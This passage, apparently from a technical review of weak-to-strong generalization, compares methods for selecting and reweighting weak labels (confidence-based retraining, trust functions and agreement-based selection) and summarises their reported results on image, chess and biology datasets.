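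A regression is most precise for inputs close to the average of its training data, so the supervisor's extra error is proportional to $(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2$, where $\eta_\ell$ and $\eta_t$ are the minority shares in its training data and in the test data. If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, the student's extra error is proportional to $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$ instead, with the same constant, where $\eta_u$ is the minority share in the student's data. For example, if the minority share is 40% in the supervisor's data, 10% in the student's and 50% in the test data, the squared difference is 0.01 for the supervisor and 0.09 for the student. If the groups are different enough, this gap outweighs everything the student gains by averaging, even with unlimited weak labels.

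The theory implies that if the supervisor learned from unbalanced data, giving the student balanced data can reduce the student's gain. Liu and colleagues observed this on four image datasets, three with misleading backgrounds and one in which age correlated with gender. They used five pretrained networks as supervisors and students and trained only the final classifier of each. When supervisor and student both trained on the original unbalanced mix, with a minority share of 5% or less, the average gain was positive on every dataset. It fell as the student's data became more balanced.

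When the supervisor's data was balanced, the gain instead fell as the student's data became less balanced. In this case the weak labels may be mostly right, but the student can fit them using the background, and simplicity bias makes this likely.

To improve the student in both situations, Liu and colleagues train it a second time:

1. They train the student on all the weak labels as usual.
2. They keep the examples on which the student itself is most confident.
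3. They train the student again on those examples with generalized cross-entropy, a loss that reduces the influence of labels the student considers unlikely.

If the student gives a weak label the probability $p$, this loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $q$ is between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.7$, a label the student gives a 1% probability adds about 1.4 to the loss. The usual loss, $-\log p$, would add 4.6, so a few wrong labels could have a large effect on the student.

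The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of imbalance. The table shows the average relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 7.02% | 21.14% |
| BFFHQ (age and gender) | 4.32% | 3.81% |
| BG-COCO (cats, dogs and scenes) | 7.50% | 7.73% |
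| ImageNet-9 (objects and backgrounds) | 11.73% | Not defined |

Both parts of the method helped. Retraining on every example instead of the confident ones reduced average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, depending on the dataset and the type of imbalance. Using the ordinary loss reduced it by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

Liu and colleagues suggest that selection works because it favours examples in which "all relevant features are clearly expressed". Such examples probably include many overlap points, but the researchers did not measure which patterns they contained. They also found that the confident group lost a larger share of minority examples when the supervisor was trained on unbalanced data and the student's data was balanced. Those are the photos the supervisor is most likely to mislabel, so cleaner labels could again explain much of the gain.

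Misleading patterns are a risk for overlap selection because Algorithm 2 treats the supervisor's confidence as a sign that a useful easy pattern is present. The cow on sand would pass the confidence cut. If it also resembled photos in the hard-only group, the algorithm would select it as an overlap point with the wrong label.

### Does an example's value depend only on its label?

*Trust Functions* includes an experiment that holds label accuracy fixed. The researchers took the chess puzzles that the trust function had selected and replaced the weak labels with the dataset's own answers. They compared students trained on these puzzles with students trained on the same number of random puzzles, also with the dataset's answers:

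| Student's parameters | Puzzles selected by trust score | Random puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| 4 billion | 35.3% | 36.3% |
| 8 billion | 36.2% | 37.0% |
| 14 billion | 43.6% | 39.9% |

All the labels are correct by the dataset's standard, so any real difference in the students' scores must come from the puzzles themselves. The largest student scored 3.7 points higher with the selected puzzles than with random ones, which supports the idea that an example's value depends on more than the accuracy of its label. But the two middle students did slightly better with random puzzles, and the study did not measure which patterns the puzzles contained, so it does not show that overlap makes an example valuable.

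Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make a similar argument about supervisors. Their students are linear learners, which can pick up some of a supervisor's errors and filter out others. In one example, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference comes entirely from which of the supervisors' errors the student can reproduce.

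Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot always show whether a supervisor is useful. They construct two situations in which the inputs and the supervisors' answers are identical but the true labels differ. Training on one supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in the first situation and increases it by 1 in the second. Without true labels or further assumptions, no method could distinguish the two.

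This is a useful warning for overlap selection, which relies on assumptions about what low confidence and similarity mean. But the results are about choosing and combining supervisors, so they support the claim about individual examples only by analogy.

Chan and colleagues apply a similar idea to individual training labels in their work on biological reasoning. They sort the weak labels for reasoning steps by whether the supervisors agree on the step and whether they tend to agree on the 20 most similar steps. They then choose reasoning chains so that each of the four resulting groups makes up as close to 25% of the steps as possible. Keeping only the steps with both kinds of agreement would be best if only label accuracy mattered, but Chan and colleagues argue that agreement on many of these steps is trivial.

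One of these groups closely resembles the overlap points that Algorithm 2 selects. The supervisors agree on the steps in this group but disagree about similar steps, so each step has a fairly reliable label and resembles examples with unreliable ones. Chan and colleagues report competitive performance with fewer weakly labelled steps, which fits the claim that the most reliable labels are not always the most useful. However, no expert checked the weak labels, so it is hard to separate a step's content from the accuracy of its label. Supervisors may also disagree about a step because it is ambiguous rather than because it contains a hard pattern.

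### Comparing the rules directly

No published study appears to compare overlap selection directly with any of these rules. For source selection, Shin and colleagues compared their method only with random sampling and, on synthetic data, an oracle. *Trust Functions* compares the trust function with confidence, agreement between two supervisors, and separate reward models, but not with overlap selection. Liu and colleagues cite the overlap paper but compare their method mainly with ordinary weak-to-strong training and variants of their own method.

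OpenBookQA would be a good first test, because the choice of examples made a large difference there. Researchers could run Algorithm 2 on the same weak labels, select as many questions as the trust function did, and train the same 13-billion-parameter student. They could also count how many questions both rules selected. If the two sets were nearly the same, the trust function might already be selecting overlap points. If they differed, the students' accuracy would show which rule worked better.
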